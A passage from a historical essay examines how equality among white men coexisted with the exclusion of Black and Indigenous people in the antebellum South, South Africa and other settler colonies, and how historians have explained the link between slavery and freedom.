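Southern states also tightened their laws on slavery. Almost all of them made it harder for owners to free their slaves, and many ordered freed people to leave. Several southwestern states, where cotton was most profitable, banned private emancipation altogether. Legislatures set severe punishments for anyone who spread ideas of freedom among slaves.

The courts gave slaves little protection from violence. In *State v. Mann* (1829), North Carolina's supreme court overturned the conviction of a man who had shot and wounded Lydia, a slave he had hired, as she ran from a whipping. Judge Thomas Ruffin wrote that the master's power "must be absolute". The Athenian law against hybris at least allowed any citizen to bring a case like hers.

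It is hard to say how much of this came from the wider white franchise. In 1831 Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia in which slaves killed more than fifty white people. Afterwards, frightened legislators across the South passed stricter laws, and they would probably have done so whoever had elected them.

### The changing standard for a voter

Once a state stopped requiring voters to own land, it had to decide what else made a man fit to vote. Many reformers argued that men earned the vote by serving the state as taxpayers or soldiers. Free Black men had done both, so this argument was a problem for delegates who wanted an all-white electorate.

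*Suffrage Reconstructed* describes the arguments at North Carolina's constitutional convention of 1835. Weldon Edwards said it would be wrong to keep taxing free Black men while denying them a vote. Joseph Daniel, who proposed letting Black men with enough property keep the vote, recalled that a number of them had served in the Revolutionary army. James Bryan replied that slaves had also fought in that war, and that nobody wanted to enfranchise them.

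Jesse Wilson pointed out that a white man could walk into a free Black man's house and abuse his family, and the courts would not accept the Black man's testimony against him. Wilson used this to argue against letting free Black men vote, not to argue for changing the law of evidence. He asked why the state should trust a man with a vote when it did not trust him as a witness. Hugh McQueen said, more frankly, that no education or change of circumstances would ever reconcile white people to Black voters.

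Northern delegates argued in much the same way. Erastus Root told New York's convention of 1821 that Black men had no claim to the vote because nobody required them to defend the country. Robert Clarke answered that Black men had volunteered in two wars. In Pennsylvania, John Sterigere denied that any Black man from the state had shed blood in the Revolution. By 1838 his colleague Charles Brown had stopped arguing about service and said that God and nature had marked the races as distinct.

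These debates illustrate the closure test. Whenever Black men met a standard, the majority replaced it, until it settled on one that nobody could meet by effort. Like Athens in 403 BC, the conventions were weighing service that the excluded had already given, so they could ignore it without losing anything.

White women met some of these standards too, but delegates hardly discussed them except to win an argument about Black men. In Pennsylvania, John McCahen praised white women's patriotism at length to show that patriotism did not entitle anyone to vote. New Jersey had let women with property vote since the Revolution, but took the vote from them in the same 1807 law that excluded Black men.

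### Slavery as the source of white equality

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, argued in his *Speech on the Oregon Bill* of June 1848 against any law to keep slavery out of the western territories. Northerners objected that white labourers would avoid a slave territory because working beside slaves would degrade them. Calhoun replied that the poorest white southerner would refuse to be a personal servant but felt no shame in working in the fields beside slaves. In the countryside, he said, such a man could even claim a seat at his employer's table. Calhoun described the two great divisions of southern society as "not the rich and poor, but white and black".

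He offered poor white men equal standing, and the rich gave up very little by granting it. A planter could share his table with a hired man and keep all his property. W. E. B. Du Bois later wrote of a "psychological wage" that white workers received for being white.

In the same speech Calhoun attacked the idea that all men are born free and equal. He said that only infants are born, and that infants are neither free nor equal. He held that liberty is a reward for intelligence and virtue, and that a people should have as much of it as they are fit for. But he judged fitness by race rather than individually, so an ignorant white man kept his liberty and no Black man could earn it, however learned he was.

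Ten years later James Henry Hammond, another South Carolina senator, gave the argument its best-known image, the mudsill, which is the lowest timber of a building and rests directly on the ground. In *The 'Mudsill' Theory*, Hammond argued that every society needs a class with "a low order of intellect and but little skill" to do its drudgery, because without one it could have no class to lead progress and refinement. He thought the South was fortunate to have found another race for the purpose.

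Hammond then argued that the North's hired labourers were essentially slaves, and much more dangerous than the South's. He said they were white, felt their degradation, and could vote, so if they ever combined, they could peacefully divide up the property of the rich. Southern slaves could not vote, and Hammond thought their exclusion made democracy safe for property. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* cites him for the view that the drudgery of slaves was the basis of white men's equality.

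Hammond said little about the white southerners who also lived by daily labour. They too could vote, and by his reasoning about the North, they were essentially slaves.

Alexander Stephens gave his *Corner Stone Speech* in Savannah in March 1861, as vice-president of the Confederacy, the slave states that had just left the Union. A newspaper reporter took down his words. Stephens said that earlier governments had wrongly subordinated certain classes of their own race. In the Confederacy, he said, all white people, rich or poor, would be "equal in the eye of the law", and he claimed that slavery was the natural condition of Black people.

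He admitted that Thomas Jefferson and most leading statesmen of Jefferson's time had thought slavery wrong in principle, and that many in his audience could remember when southerners did not generally accept his view. He even conceded that if Black people were the equals of white people, as the abolitionists believed, they would be entitled to the same rights. He said the abolitionists reasoned correctly and were wrong only in that premise. So his defence of slavery depended on a factual claim about race, which some scientific writers of the time supported, including Josiah Nott, who taught that the races had separate origins.

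### Fitzhugh's alternative and Fredrickson's thesis

George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, defended slavery without claiming that white men were equal. Jefferson wrote shortly before his death in 1826 that the mass of mankind was not born with saddles on their backs for a favoured few to ride. Fitzhugh replied in *Sociology for the South* (1854) that some people were born with saddles on their backs, "and the riding does them good". A southern reviewer called the book something new under the sun.

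Fitzhugh's main target was free competition. In the passage reprinted as *George Fitzhugh Argues that Slavery is Better than Liberty and Equality, 1854*, he claims that slaves never have to compete for work or fear want in old age, and that people can feel affection for one another only where one depends on the other. According to a summary by Documenting the American South, a University of North Carolina collection, he also thought free labourers in England and France had become the slaves of society. He believed white people were innately superior, but nothing in his case against competition applied only to Black workers, so it implied that poor white men needed masters too.

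No southern politician could say that to voters, most of whom owned no slaves. This is central to George Fredrickson's argument in *The Black Image in the White Mind* (1971), on which Vickery relies. Fredrickson argued that Herrenvolk egalitarianism was the South's "dominant public ideology" because no other was likely to produce a consensus. Planters kept power only where they could win over white men who owned no slaves, so they had to address these men as equals. Politicians who came from among the small farmers were often slavery's most vehement defenders.

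Fredrickson's evidence shows what leaders had to say in public, not what they believed. Keri Leigh Merritt, a historian of the Deep South's poor whites, thinks many of those leaders did not believe in white equality. In History News Network's *Poor Whites and Slavery in the Antebellum South*, she says the leaders of secession were oligarchs who did not want poor people of any colour to vote. Her view is compatible with Fredrickson's evidence because, if she is right, planters had to praise white equality in public because they still had much to fear from white voters.

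### How equal white men were

Merritt divides the white population of South Carolina, Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi in 1860 into rough thirds. One third owned slaves or lived in families that did. Another third were farmers with their own land, along with merchants, professionals and overseers. The remaining third were poor. Slaveholding was less common across the slave states as a whole, where about a quarter of free families owned slaves.

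The poor third had no land, no slaves and less than $100 in wealth, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *From Pariahs to the Privileged*, a review of Merritt's book *Masterless Men*. Merritt cites an estimate that one slave cost the equivalent of about $130,000 today, so few labourers could hope to become masters. Another review, Daily Kos' *Masterless Men*, reports that 1,000 families held almost half of all wealth in the Deep South in 1860, while the poorest half of white people held 5 per cent. Those figures are second-hand and may be missing some qualifications. The review also reports that the share of white people who owned land and the share who owned slaves had both been falling.

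Slavery made poor white men poorer. Merritt's essay *Poor Whites and the Labor Crisis in the Slave South* (2017), published by LAWCHA, an association of labour historians, describes how more than 800,000 slaves arrived in the Deep South in the decades before the Civil War and displaced white labourers. Planters needed white labourers only at planting and harvest. For the rest of the year these men took jobs such as ditching and mining, which slaveowners often considered too dangerous for their slaves. One labourer, Isaac Grimes, remembered working with oxen for $5 a month and board. If white workers asked for more, employers could replace them with slaves.

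In December 1858, nine months after Hammond's speech, white mechanics met in Jackson, Mississippi, to complain about owners who let skilled slaves hire themselves out. R. H. Purdom, a master mechanic, warned that stopping the practice was necessary for the "permanent welfare of the institution of slavery itself". This was probably a threat to withdraw support for slavery, as Merritt reads it. But the mechanics were asking for slaves to be kept out of their trades, not for slavery to end. This would have given white workers more equality by excluding Black workers further.

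In *The Impending Crisis of the South* (1857), Hinton Rowan Helper, a white North Carolinian, called for an end to slavery, mainly for the sake of white people who owned no slaves. He wrote that the "lords of the lash" ruled poor white men as well as slaves, and that white non-slaveholders lived in a "second degree of slavery". He said they outnumbered slaveholders five to one and had never had any part in making the laws.

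Helper filled pages with figures from the 1850 census to show southerners what slavery had cost them. He valued the free states' grain, potatoes and other crops measured by the bushel at about $352 million, and the slave states' at $307 million. This comparison leaves out cotton, the South's main crop, though Helper promised to count the other farm products later in the book.

Helper also wrote that vast numbers of poor white people were "infinitely worse off" than slaves, which was false. Merritt, herself a strong critic of the planters, says there is no comparison. Courts could take a poor white family's children and bind them out to work for others, but the term always ended, and nobody could sell the children. Helper's sympathy for slaves did not last, and after the war he wrote books demanding the removal of Black people from the country. He had wanted to free white southerners from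 the planters but was content for them to remain a Herrenvolk.

### Speech, schools and the mail

The system also restricted what white people could read and say. In 1835 a crowd in Charleston, South Carolina, took abolitionist pamphlets from the post office and burned them, and the US postmaster general declined to make southern postmasters deliver such material. Merritt writes that slaveholders and their allies continually searched mail and books, often in post offices. Vigilantes might whip a man for reading or saying the wrong things, tar and feather him, shave his head or drive him out of the community, and sometimes they killed him. Myrdal writes that a white dissenter who stayed in the South risked losing social status, a livelihood, liberty and, in extreme cases, life.

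The Deep South had essentially no public schools before the war, partly because poor families needed their children's labour and often lived far from any town. But Merritt argues that the elite also preferred poor white people to be illiterate, because those who could read might learn about wages in the free states or teach slaves to read. Slaves and poor white people already traded food and liquor illegally, so reading lessons would have been easy to add.

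Helper wrote most of his book in Baltimore but published it in New York. Publishing it in Maryland, a slave state, would have been illegal, according to WordDisk's *The Impending Crisis of the South*.

According to NCpedia's *The Impending Crisis of the South*, the book attracted little notice until 1858, when the New York editor Horace Greeley began work on a shorter version and collected endorsements from Republican politicians. One of them, John Sherman, stood for Speaker of the US House of Representatives in 1859. Southern members attacked him over the book in a long and violent debate, and he never got the post. In 1860 a North Carolina court sentenced a preacher, Daniel Worth, to a year in prison for circulating the book.

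It is therefore difficult to know how many poor white southerners agreed with Helper. Most could not have read him, and those who agreed had good reason to keep quiet. The apparent consensus behind white equality existed partly because people who questioned it were punished.

### What the vote was worth

Planters courted poor white men's votes carefully, so those votes were probably not the sham that Helper thought they were. But they did little to change how white southerners lived. Bateman concluded that ending property and tax tests for voting did not upend antebellum politics (PoliSciData, *Expanding the Franchise Didn't Upend Antebellum Politics*). Merritt points out that slaveholders, or people connected to them, held all the local offices.

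Vickery concludes that equality among southern whites remained a myth. Small farmers beat the planters in elections but left the planters' wealth alone, and Jacksonian politicians never touched the property rights on which slavery rested. Many farmers may have wanted a chance to rise more than equality, and in the South a man rose by buying land and slaves. They put their energy into defending slavery and disfranchising free Black men, whom they saw as competitors. Following Fredrickson, Vickery suggests that the gap between the creed of white equality and their own lives made them more hostile to Black people.

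Secession tested the creed further. Southern newspapers warned poor white people that emancipation would make them the slaves of Black people, and that rich families could leave but poor ones would have to stay and face a race war. Merritt finds that most poor white people in the Deep South still wanted to be left alone, and that vigilantes forced many of the men to enlist by threatening to kill them, even before conscription began in April 1862. That October, the Confederate Congress exempted one white man on each plantation with twenty or more slaves.

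## South Africa and the settler colonies: self-government for settlers only

Poor white men in the American South got a vote and much praise. White governments in South Africa eventually gave poor white people jobs, high wages and pensions as well, and the low wages of Africans paid for much of this. This took more than a century, during which settlers gradually took power from the imperial government in London. The people they ruled were usually worse off as a result.

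### Equality among burghers

The Dutch East India Company, which founded the Cape Colony in 1652, controlled Cape Town but had little hold on the outlying farming districts, known as the platteland. The burghers there (settlers who did not work for the Company) often refused to pay its taxes. Vickery describes a society with only minor differences in wealth, in which no white man thought another his better. When the ideas of the French Revolution reached the frontier, farmers gladly adopted them, partly as arguments against the Company, but saw no reason to apply them to their slaves or their Khoikhoi servants. The Khoikhoi were herders whose land the farmers had taken. Those who were still independent avoided the farmers because they expected better treatment from Company officials.

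Britain took the Cape for good in 1806 and, under pressure from missionaries, began to interfere in how masters treated their servants. A code of 1809 gave servants some legal standing. In 1812 travelling judges punished masters for breaking it, and burghers bitterly resented this. Ordinance 50 of 1828 abolished the pass and vagrancy laws that employers had used to control free Coloured workers, and made those workers the legal equals of white people. Britain freed the slaves between 1834 and 1838.

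About 14,000 burghers left the colony in the Great Trek between 1836 and 1845. They were short of land, felt unsafe on the frontier and thought the government had sided with their Xhosa enemies after the war of 1834–35. But race was central. A relative of one of the leaders wrote that the trekkers left less because the slaves had been freed than because the freed slaves had been placed "on an equal footing with Christians".

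The trekkers founded two republics in the interior, the Orange Free State and the South African Republic, usually called the Transvaal. Every white man could vote, and an ordinary burgher could visit the president. The Transvaal's constitution ruled out equality between white and non-white people in church or state. Non-white people could not vote or own land or guns, and they had to carry passes. Britain had agreed to leave the republics alone on the condition that they had no slavery, but burghers captured African children in raids and kept them as "apprentices".

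Vickery thinks a Jacksonian small farmer who truly wanted equality might have regarded the Free State as a utopia. White men there were roughly equal in property as well as in votes, which was never true in the South. This equality depended on plentiful land taken from Africans, and when the land ran short, many burghers became tenants on other men's farms.

### The Cape's colour-blind vote

The Cape Colony, by contrast, let any man with property worth £25 vote, whatever his colour, when it got its own parliament in 1853. The threshold was low for its time, and officials counted land that Africans held in common. William Porter, the attorney-general, told nervous white voters that he would rather meet a Khoikhoi man at the hustings than in the wilds with a gun on his shoulder. Some Khoikhoi had taken up arms in 1851, when they joined the Xhosa in a war against the colony.

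Some Cape politicians sincerely believed in a colour-blind vote, but Vickery doubts that the burghers would have adopted one without British authority over them. The property test also left white voters in firm control. One of the new parliament's first measures was an 1856 Masters and Servants law that tightened employers' hold on their workers, most of whom were Coloured. Coloured people found they could expect more from appointed magistrates than from the representatives their employers elected.

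The Cape parliament changed the rules as more Africans registered to vote. In 1887 it stopped counting communal land toward the property test. Xhosa politicians called this "sewing up the mouth" and signed up so many other qualified men that the number of Black voters had recovered by 1891. In 1892 the government of Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate, raised the property test to £75 and required voters to be able to write. Some poor white men lost the vote too. Roughly three-quarters of the colony's population was not white, but by 1908 Coloured and African men made up about 15 per cent of its voters (22,784 of 152,221), and no African ever sat in its parliament.

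Gerring and Apfeld (2018), in *Global Democracy for Europeans*, treat democracy outside Europe as a club that Europeans ran for their own benefit. They argue that Europeans admitted others most readily where those others were too few to threaten European control. They cite the Cape, which they say had a larger share of Europeans than Natal or the two republics and the most liberal voting laws. The comparison does not hold for the whole period. In the 1904 census, more than a third of the people in the former Free State were white, against about a quarter in the Cape, yet no African could vote in the Free State. The narrowing of the Cape franchise fits their argument better, because settlers tolerated African voters until there were enough of them to decide elections in some districts.

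### Union and the Rand revolt

Britain annexed both republics in the South African War of 1899–1902. In the peace treaty it promised to leave the question of an African vote until the defeated republics had self-government again, so white voters would decide. When delegates from the four colonies met in 1908 to plan a union, the Cape's prime minister, John X. Merriman, wanted its franchise extended to the whole country, but the northern delegates refused. The compromise let the Cape keep its franchise but reserved seats in the national Parliament for white men. To take the vote from Cape residents because of their race, Parliament would need a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. African and Coloured leaders went to London to object, but the British Parliament approved the plan, and the Union of South Africa began in 1910.

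By then the gold mines of the Rand, around Johannesburg, dominated the economy. Johnstone's *Class conflict and colour bars in the South African gold mining industry* puts the workforce at about 20,000 white workers, mainly artisans and overseers, and nearly 200,000 Africans. White miners cost far more to employ and feared that the owners would replace them. They had struck over this in 1907, and in 1911 they got a law reserving some skilled jobs for white men.

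In 1922, after the price of gold had fallen by 35 per cent, mine owners announced that they would replace some white workers with Black ones. About 22,000 miners went on strike. On one banner, they called on the workers of the world to unite and fight for a white South Africa, and some strikers attacked and killed Black people. The prime minister, Jan Smuts, sent in troops with artillery and aircraft. Vickery puts the toll at 247 dead and 591 injured, and the government later hanged several rebels.

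The strikers lost, but white opinion was shocked, and Smuts lost the 1924 election to an alliance of the white Labour Party and J. B. M. Hertzog's National Party. The new government gave the miners much of what they had fought for. It restored the reservation of skilled mining jobs, which a court had struck down, and kept a law from Smuts's last months in office that excluded Africans from the official wage-bargaining system. It also adopted a "civilized labour" policy, under which employers were to hire white people first and pay them several times what non-white workers got for the same job. On the state railways and harbours, the white share of the workforce rose from 9.5 to 39.3 per cent between 1924 and 1933, while the African share fell from 75 to 48.9 per cent.

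African miners had no such second chance, because no government had to fear their votes. In August 1946 some 70,000 of them struck for higher pay, and police drove them back to work within a week, killing at least nine.

### Removing the other voters

After white women gained the vote in 1930 and property tests for white men ended in 1931, all white adults in the Cape could vote, while Black and Coloured men still had to prove that they owned or earned enough and could write. Another 1931 law let officials make non-white voters prove this in person.

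Hertzog proposed taking Africans off the Cape's common roll in 1926 because he feared they would one day outnumber white voters. He needed ten years to assemble the required two-thirds majority. The 1936 law moved the Cape's African voters, about 11,000 people, to a separate roll that elected three white members of Parliament. A new Native Representative Council could debate but had no power. Hertzog regarded Coloured people as allies against Africans and suggested giving them the vote in the north, but Parliament never did.

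The National Party, now under D. F. Malan, won the election of 1948 on a programme of apartheid, or "apartness". In 1951 it used an ordinary majority to pass a law removing Coloured voters from the common roll. The country's highest court struck the law down because the constitution required a two-thirds majority. Tens of thousands of white war veterans joined protests in defence of the constitution. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, filled it with supporters and got the two-thirds majority it needed in 1956.

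The rules that white politicians had made to bind one another therefore protected Coloured voters, but only for about five years. After that, they were left with four white representatives, whom they lost in 1970. Parliament had voted in 1959 to abolish the three seats for African voters.

Meanwhile the government had classified every person by race, assigned each race its own residential areas and placed African schools under a separate system with far less money. It gave the reserves, about 13 per cent of the land, their own governments and called them homelands. From 1970 it made every African a citizen of a homeland, including people who had never lived in one. It declared four of the homelands independent between 1976 and 1981, but no other country recognised them. The minister in charge, Connie Mulder, said in 1978 that once this policy was complete, no Black person would have South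 African citizenship. The government would then have made most of its population foreigners without moving its borders or giving up its power over them.

### Wages and pensions

In 1971 the average white mineworker earned nearly 20 times as much as the average African mineworker, according to Siebert, in *Influx control, the colour bar, minimum wage legislation and the earnings gap*. African miners also received part of their pay in kind, but when Siebert adds half to their cash wages to allow for this, the ratio is still about 13. In private manufacturing and construction the ratio was about 6. These are averages across all jobs, so they do not measure unequal pay for the same work. But the law kept Africans out of skilled jobs, and the state spent little on their schools.

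Wilson's *Labour in the South African Gold Mines 1911–1969* (2011, first published in 1972) found that African miners' real wages were probably lower in 1969 than in 1911. The mining companies had agreed among themselves to hold Black wages down, and white miners had received all the gains from higher productivity.

The wage gap in manufacturing narrowed during the Second World War, when white workers joined the army, Africans moved into better jobs and African trade unions grew. It widened for most of the years after 1949, as the government set up labour bureaux to control who could work in the cities. Africans who left a job risked expulsion to the countryside, so employers had less reason to raise wages to keep them. Siebert reports that convictions under the pass laws in 1960 equalled 14 per cent of the African workforce outside farming, but he says his statistical test of the effect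 of these controls is fragile. The ratio fell again in the early 1970s, to about 11 in mining by 1974, when the mines had fewer foreign workers and needed to compete for South African ones.

Van den Berghe had argued that racial rule of this kind was incompatible with an industrial economy, and that the contradictions between the two were steadily worsening. In 1967 he conceded that, if anything, he had expected change too soon. The labour bureaux help explain why change was slow, because they let factories use African workers while denying those workers most of the bargaining power a growing economy would have given them.

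State pensions followed the same racial hierarchy. *The 1944 Pension Laws Amendment Bill* (Sagner, 1998) describes how the government introduced old-age pensions for white and Coloured people in 1928, partly to win over white labour. It extended them to Africans in 1944, at no more than £12 a year in cities, £9 in towns and £6 in the countryside. After 1948, the National Party tried to cut the number of African pensioners. One magistrate thought it excessive for more than 3 per cent of people in his district to draw a pension. Another reported that pensioners in his district were living below the breadline despite the payments.

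The average African pension rose by 59 per cent in real terms between 1948 and 1955, even though the government was committed to spending less on Africans. Sagner attributes this partly to a bonus with which the government in effect admitted how poor the pensioners were. Whole families in the reserves lived on these pensions, which the recipients regarded as a right they had earned by paying taxes.

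The pension gap lasted almost as long as white rule. In 1989, a white pensioner still received R100 more than a Black one, and Black pensioners were paid only every second month, according to Learn and Teach's magazine article *The pension struggle* (1989). The *National Report on the Status of Older People* (2002) dates the end of racial pension rates to October 1993, six months before the first election in which every adult could vote.

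### Why white equality came closer here

South Africa had about 300,000 poor white people in 1932, roughly a sixth of its white population, and hardly any by the end of the decade. Vickery gives several reasons why the American South saw no similar change. Nearly all of South Africa's poor white people were Afrikaners, and Afrikaner nationalists saw their poverty as a threat to the survival of the nation, so poor white people had a strong claim on richer ones. Afrikaners also had a real egalitarian past to defend. Reformers in the American South were often middle-class townspeople, who may have liked having a class of white people below them.

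Vickery's last reason is the ratio of white to Black people. White people were about a fifth of South Africa's population in the 1930s, so the state could raise white wages by holding down those of a much larger group. In the American South around 1900, white people outnumbered Black people about two to one. He writes that the region had "too few blacks to exploit and too many whites to support".

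He only suggests this, and he also credits the boom that followed when South Africa left the gold standard in 1932. If he is right, white equality was more genuine in South Africa than in the American South partly because so many people were excluded, which also gave white voters more to lose by sharing power.

### Settler legislatures in other colonies

In *Democratic Contradictions in European Settler Colonies*, Paine (2019) studied 144 colonies between the seventeenth and twentieth centuries and found that only British settler colonies consistently had elected legislatures early, because their settlers came from a country with a parliament. These settlers then resisted widening the vote, since most were a landowning minority who expected a majority government to take their land. Paine therefore rejected the idea that settler colonies had the advantage described by the political scientist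 Robert Dahl, who argued that democracy is safest where a small elite learns to compete peacefully for office before everyone else gets the vote.

An earlier version of the study, *Colonial Institutions and Democracy* (Paine 2018), covers 119 colonies. It classes a colony as a settler colony if Europeans ever made up at least 5 per cent of the population. Between 1600 and 1945, a British settler colony had an estimated 71 per cent chance of having an elected legislature in any given year. The estimate was 13 per cent for other British colonies and about 10 per cent for the colonies of other powers, with or without settlers.

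Paine then compared 43 African countries between 1955 and 1970, when most of the continent was gaining independence. In countries with few settlers, about 70 per cent of the population could legally vote, compared with 26 per cent in the settler colonies. The comparison included only six settler colonies, so the exact size of the difference means little. But all six went through a major war of liberation before majority rule.

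Planters in the British Caribbean had run their own affairs for some two centuries, but they gave up their legislatures rather than share power with the Black majority. After slavery ended in the 1830s, they raised the property tests for new voters, and in 1863 Jamaica had 1,457 voters among some 441,000 people. Two years later, after former slaves led a revolt at Morant Bay, Jamaica's assembly voted to abolish itself and accept direct rule from London. Most of the other islands followed.

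*Colonial Origins of Democracy and Dictatorship* (Lee and Paine, 2024) explains why settlers usually got elections before anyone else. Settlers had allies in the metropole, they could cripple a colony's economy by refusing to take part in it, and sometimes they could threaten revolt. Other groups won concessions in narrower circumstances, either where a middle class could lobby in the colonisers' language or after 1945, when rebels could often find foreign support. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, white people became the majority, so a broad franchise seldom threatened the white elite.

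### Algeria and Australia

French Algeria had no sovereign parliament, but its settlers elected members of the French parliament. Muslims were French subjects and could become full citizens only by giving up Islamic law in matters such as marriage and inheritance, which very few did. In 1936 the French government proposed granting citizenship to some 21,000 educated or decorated Muslims without requiring them to give up Islamic law. Settler mayors threatened to resign together, and the bill never came to a vote.

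In 1947 France gave Algeria an assembly elected by two colleges of voters. The first college had about half a million voters, nearly all of them European, and the second had well over a million, all Muslim men. Each college elected 60 members, although Algeria had about eight million Muslims and fewer than a million Europeans. Settlers and officials would not accept even this much Muslim representation, so they rigged the 1948 election and arrested many of the nationalist candidates. War broke out in 1954, and most of the Europeans fled when Algeria became independent in 1962.

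Paine's explanation works well for Algeria, where Europeans were about a tenth of the population and held much of the best land. It works less well for Australia, where Aboriginal people were perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of the population in 1901 and could not have outvoted the settlers.

The Commonwealth Franchise Act of 1902 gave nearly all white women in Australia the right to vote and stand in national elections, which no other country then allowed. The same law barred any "aboriginal native" of Australia, Asia, Africa or the Pacific islands from the electoral roll, unless a constitutional clause protecting existing state voters applied. Officials read the clause narrowly, so it helped only people already on a state roll.

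The government's own bill would have included Aboriginal people, but Parliament removed them. One senator, Alexander Matheson, found it repugnant that an Aboriginal woman should have the same right that Parliament was giving to "our wives and daughters". His objection was about rank, not about losing land or elections, and extending the vote to more white people seems to have made rank matter more to him. Parliament did not give all Aboriginal people the federal vote until 1962.

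The voting ban on Pacific islanders exempted Māori from New Zealand, so a Māori man who had moved to Sydney could enrol to vote when most Aboriginal men born there could not. Māori already had the vote at home, and some Australian politicians still hoped that New Zealand would join their federation.

### The Māori seats

Britain promised Māori the rights of British subjects in the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, but New Zealand's constitution of 1852 required voters to hold property individually. Most Māori held land in common, so hardly any qualified. In 1867 New Zealand's parliament created four Māori seats, and all Māori men aged 21 or over could vote for them without owning property. All European men got the vote twelve years later.

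War was a major reason for the change. Māori had fought British and colonial forces through much of the 1860s, and at Gate Pā in 1864 about 230 defenders repelled an assault by some 1,700 troops. By 1867 Britain had started to withdraw its regiments and expected the settlers to pay for their own defence. Donald McLean, who introduced the bill, hoped that representation would help bring peace. It would also reward the tribes that had fought on the government's side, whose help the settlers still needed.

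But the settlers also had other motives. A new Native Land Court was turning communal land into individual titles, which would in time have qualified many Māori to vote in ordinary districts, where they might have decided the result. Separate seats limited this influence. They also helped restore the balance between the islands, because the South Island had gained seats after its gold rushes and three of the Māori seats were in the North Island. Parliament had a precedent in its earlier special arrangements for gold miners to vote. It created the Māori seats for only five years at first.

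Māori were also underrepresented. About 50,000 Māori had four members, while some 250,000 Europeans had 72. In proportion to their numbers, Māori would have had about fifteen.

Military strength and the treaty explain better than small numbers why Māori gained rights sooner than Aboriginal people. Gerring and Apfeld list Māori among the peoples who gained rights quickly because they were few, but Māori were about a sixth of New Zealand's population in 1867, a far larger share than Aboriginal people made up in Australia in 1902. Aboriginal people had also resisted settlers, but in smaller groups, and no Australian government had needed them as allies.

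Military strength alone was not enough to win representation. The Zulu destroyed a British force at Isandlwana in 1879 but never got seats in Natal's legislature. They and other Africans outnumbered Natal's settlers by about ten to one, so a fair share of the seats would have ended settler rule. Māori were strong enough that peace with them was valuable, and too few to win an election.

The Māori seats did not end the fighting, which flared up again in 1868, or protect Māori property. The government had confiscated more than a million hectares during the wars and kept most of it. Māori held about four-fifths of the North Island in 1860 and only about two-fifths by 1890, mostly because of sales that the Land Court had made easier. Parliament made the seats permanent in 1876 and kept the number at four until the 1990s, regardless of the size of the Māori population.

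## Does equality inside the group cause the exclusion of others?

Equality among insiders and harsh rule over everyone else went together in Athens, the American South and the Boer republics, but neither may have caused the other. Some historians suggest that exclusion came first and made it easier for insiders to treat one another as equals. Others suggest that insiders first gained freedom or power, which led them to shut other people out. Equality among insiders is in itself dangerous to outsiders only if it causes their exclusion.

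### Who did the work in Athens

The simplest argument is that self-government takes more time than poor men can spare, so a democracy of poor men needs somebody else to do their work. Athens did need a lot of its citizens' time for juries and the council, but many citizens still worked for a living, and the city could pay them to serve. According to a London Review of Books essay on Moses Finley, only about 15 to 20 per cent of citizens normally attended the assembly, even after the city began paying them to come. The essay also suggests that democracy depended on the empire, whose prosperity helped to pay officeholders. Yet Athens introduced pay for the assembly only after it had lost the empire.

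Finley rejected the view of an earlier historian, Eduard Meyer, that slavery and democracy were linked. But he also wrote of "the advance, hand in hand, of freedom and slavery", and in his explanation freedom comes first. He thought a demand for slaves arose where some people owned more land than their families could work, could sell what it produced, and could not find the labour at home. The last condition was decisive. Solon had made it illegal to enslave Athenians, so rich landowners bought foreigners.

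In this argument equality does lead to exclusion, but the only equality required is a right of citizens not to be enslaved. Rome banned debt bondage for citizens in the fourth century BC and went on to import slaves in enormous numbers, although its voting system always favoured the rich. *Greek Slavery in a Near Eastern Context* (Lewis 2011) compares Greek slavery with slavery further east, and Lewis has since argued that Finley exaggerated the difference. If kingdoms with no citizens in the Greek sense also treated slaves as outright property, a free citizenry was not necessary for landowners to want slaves.

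### Slavery and the value of freedom

The sociologist Orlando Patterson argued in *Freedom in the Making of Western Culture* (1991) that people learn to value freedom by seeing what it is like to lack it. Where there are slaves, free people come to define themselves as people who are not slaves. In time they treat freedom as something the state owes them.

One objection to Patterson is that slavery existed almost everywhere in the ancient world, yet most slave societies did not make freedom a supreme value. He replied that in most of them a freed slave wanted a place in a family or under a patron, and free people saw no reason to adopt a slave's hopes as their own ideal. In Greece, small farmers were bargaining with the rich while the rich were buying many foreign slaves, and the farmers' status as free men gave them a claim that slaves lacked. Patterson concluded that slavery was necessary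 but not sufficient for the ideal of freedom. This is hard to test because there were hardly any ancient societies without slaves to use as a comparison.

Even if Patterson is right about how the ideal of freedom originated, people can keep valuing it after slavery ends. The excluded can also adopt it, and Patterson thought that slaves and women were among the first to want it. Of the three kinds of freedom he distinguished, only "sovereignal" freedom, the power to do as one likes with other people, requires somebody to dominate. The other two are personal freedom and a share in government.

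### Rich and poor against a common underclass

For most of the seventeenth century, Virginia's tobacco planters relied on English servants who worked for a fixed term. As more servants lived long enough to finish their terms, the number of young, armed men without land grew. Many of them joined Nathaniel Bacon's rebellion in 1676, and the rebels burned the capital. One of the last groups to surrender consisted of about 80 Black men and 20 English servants.

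Over the following decades planters switched to African slaves. Morgan, in *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975), argued that this made white equality possible. Rich Virginians had feared the poor, but as fewer new servants arrived, there were fewer angry freedmen. The assembly also drew a sharper line between the races. In 1705 it forbade masters to whip a white Christian servant naked without a magistrate's order, and it confiscated slaves' livestock for the benefit of the parish poor. Contempt for Black people gave large and small planters something in common, so the rich could talk about equality without much risk.

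Morgan at first qualified his argument with "if the explanation I have suggested is valid", a proviso quoted in *The American Paradox of Slavery and Freedom* (2012), a blog post by a history teacher. In a later preface he wrote more firmly that the growth of freedom in the American Revolution depended "more than we like to admit" on slavery.

Allen, in *Slavery, Racism, and Democracy* (1978), complained that Morgan gave a line of defence to historians who preferred to write about the rise of liberty. Allen, a Marxist, also disputed that Virginia had run short of poor white people. He thought the planters had won their loyalty with small privileges while leaving them poor. The Deep South of 1860, where slavery helped to keep many white people poor, fits Allen's account better than Morgan's. Massachusetts is a problem for anyone who extends Morgan's thesis beyond Virginia, because its people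 were at least as keen on the Revolution as Virginians were and only about 2 per cent of them were Black.

W. E. B. Du Bois applied a similar idea to the South after the Civil War in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935). He wrote that white labourers earned little but also received "a sort of public and psychological wage". People treated them with courtesy, and they could use the public parks and the best schools. The police came from their ranks, and the courts, which depended on their votes, were lenient with them. Their votes did much less to raise their incomes. Employers benefited because white and Black workers rarely bargained together and both stayed poor.

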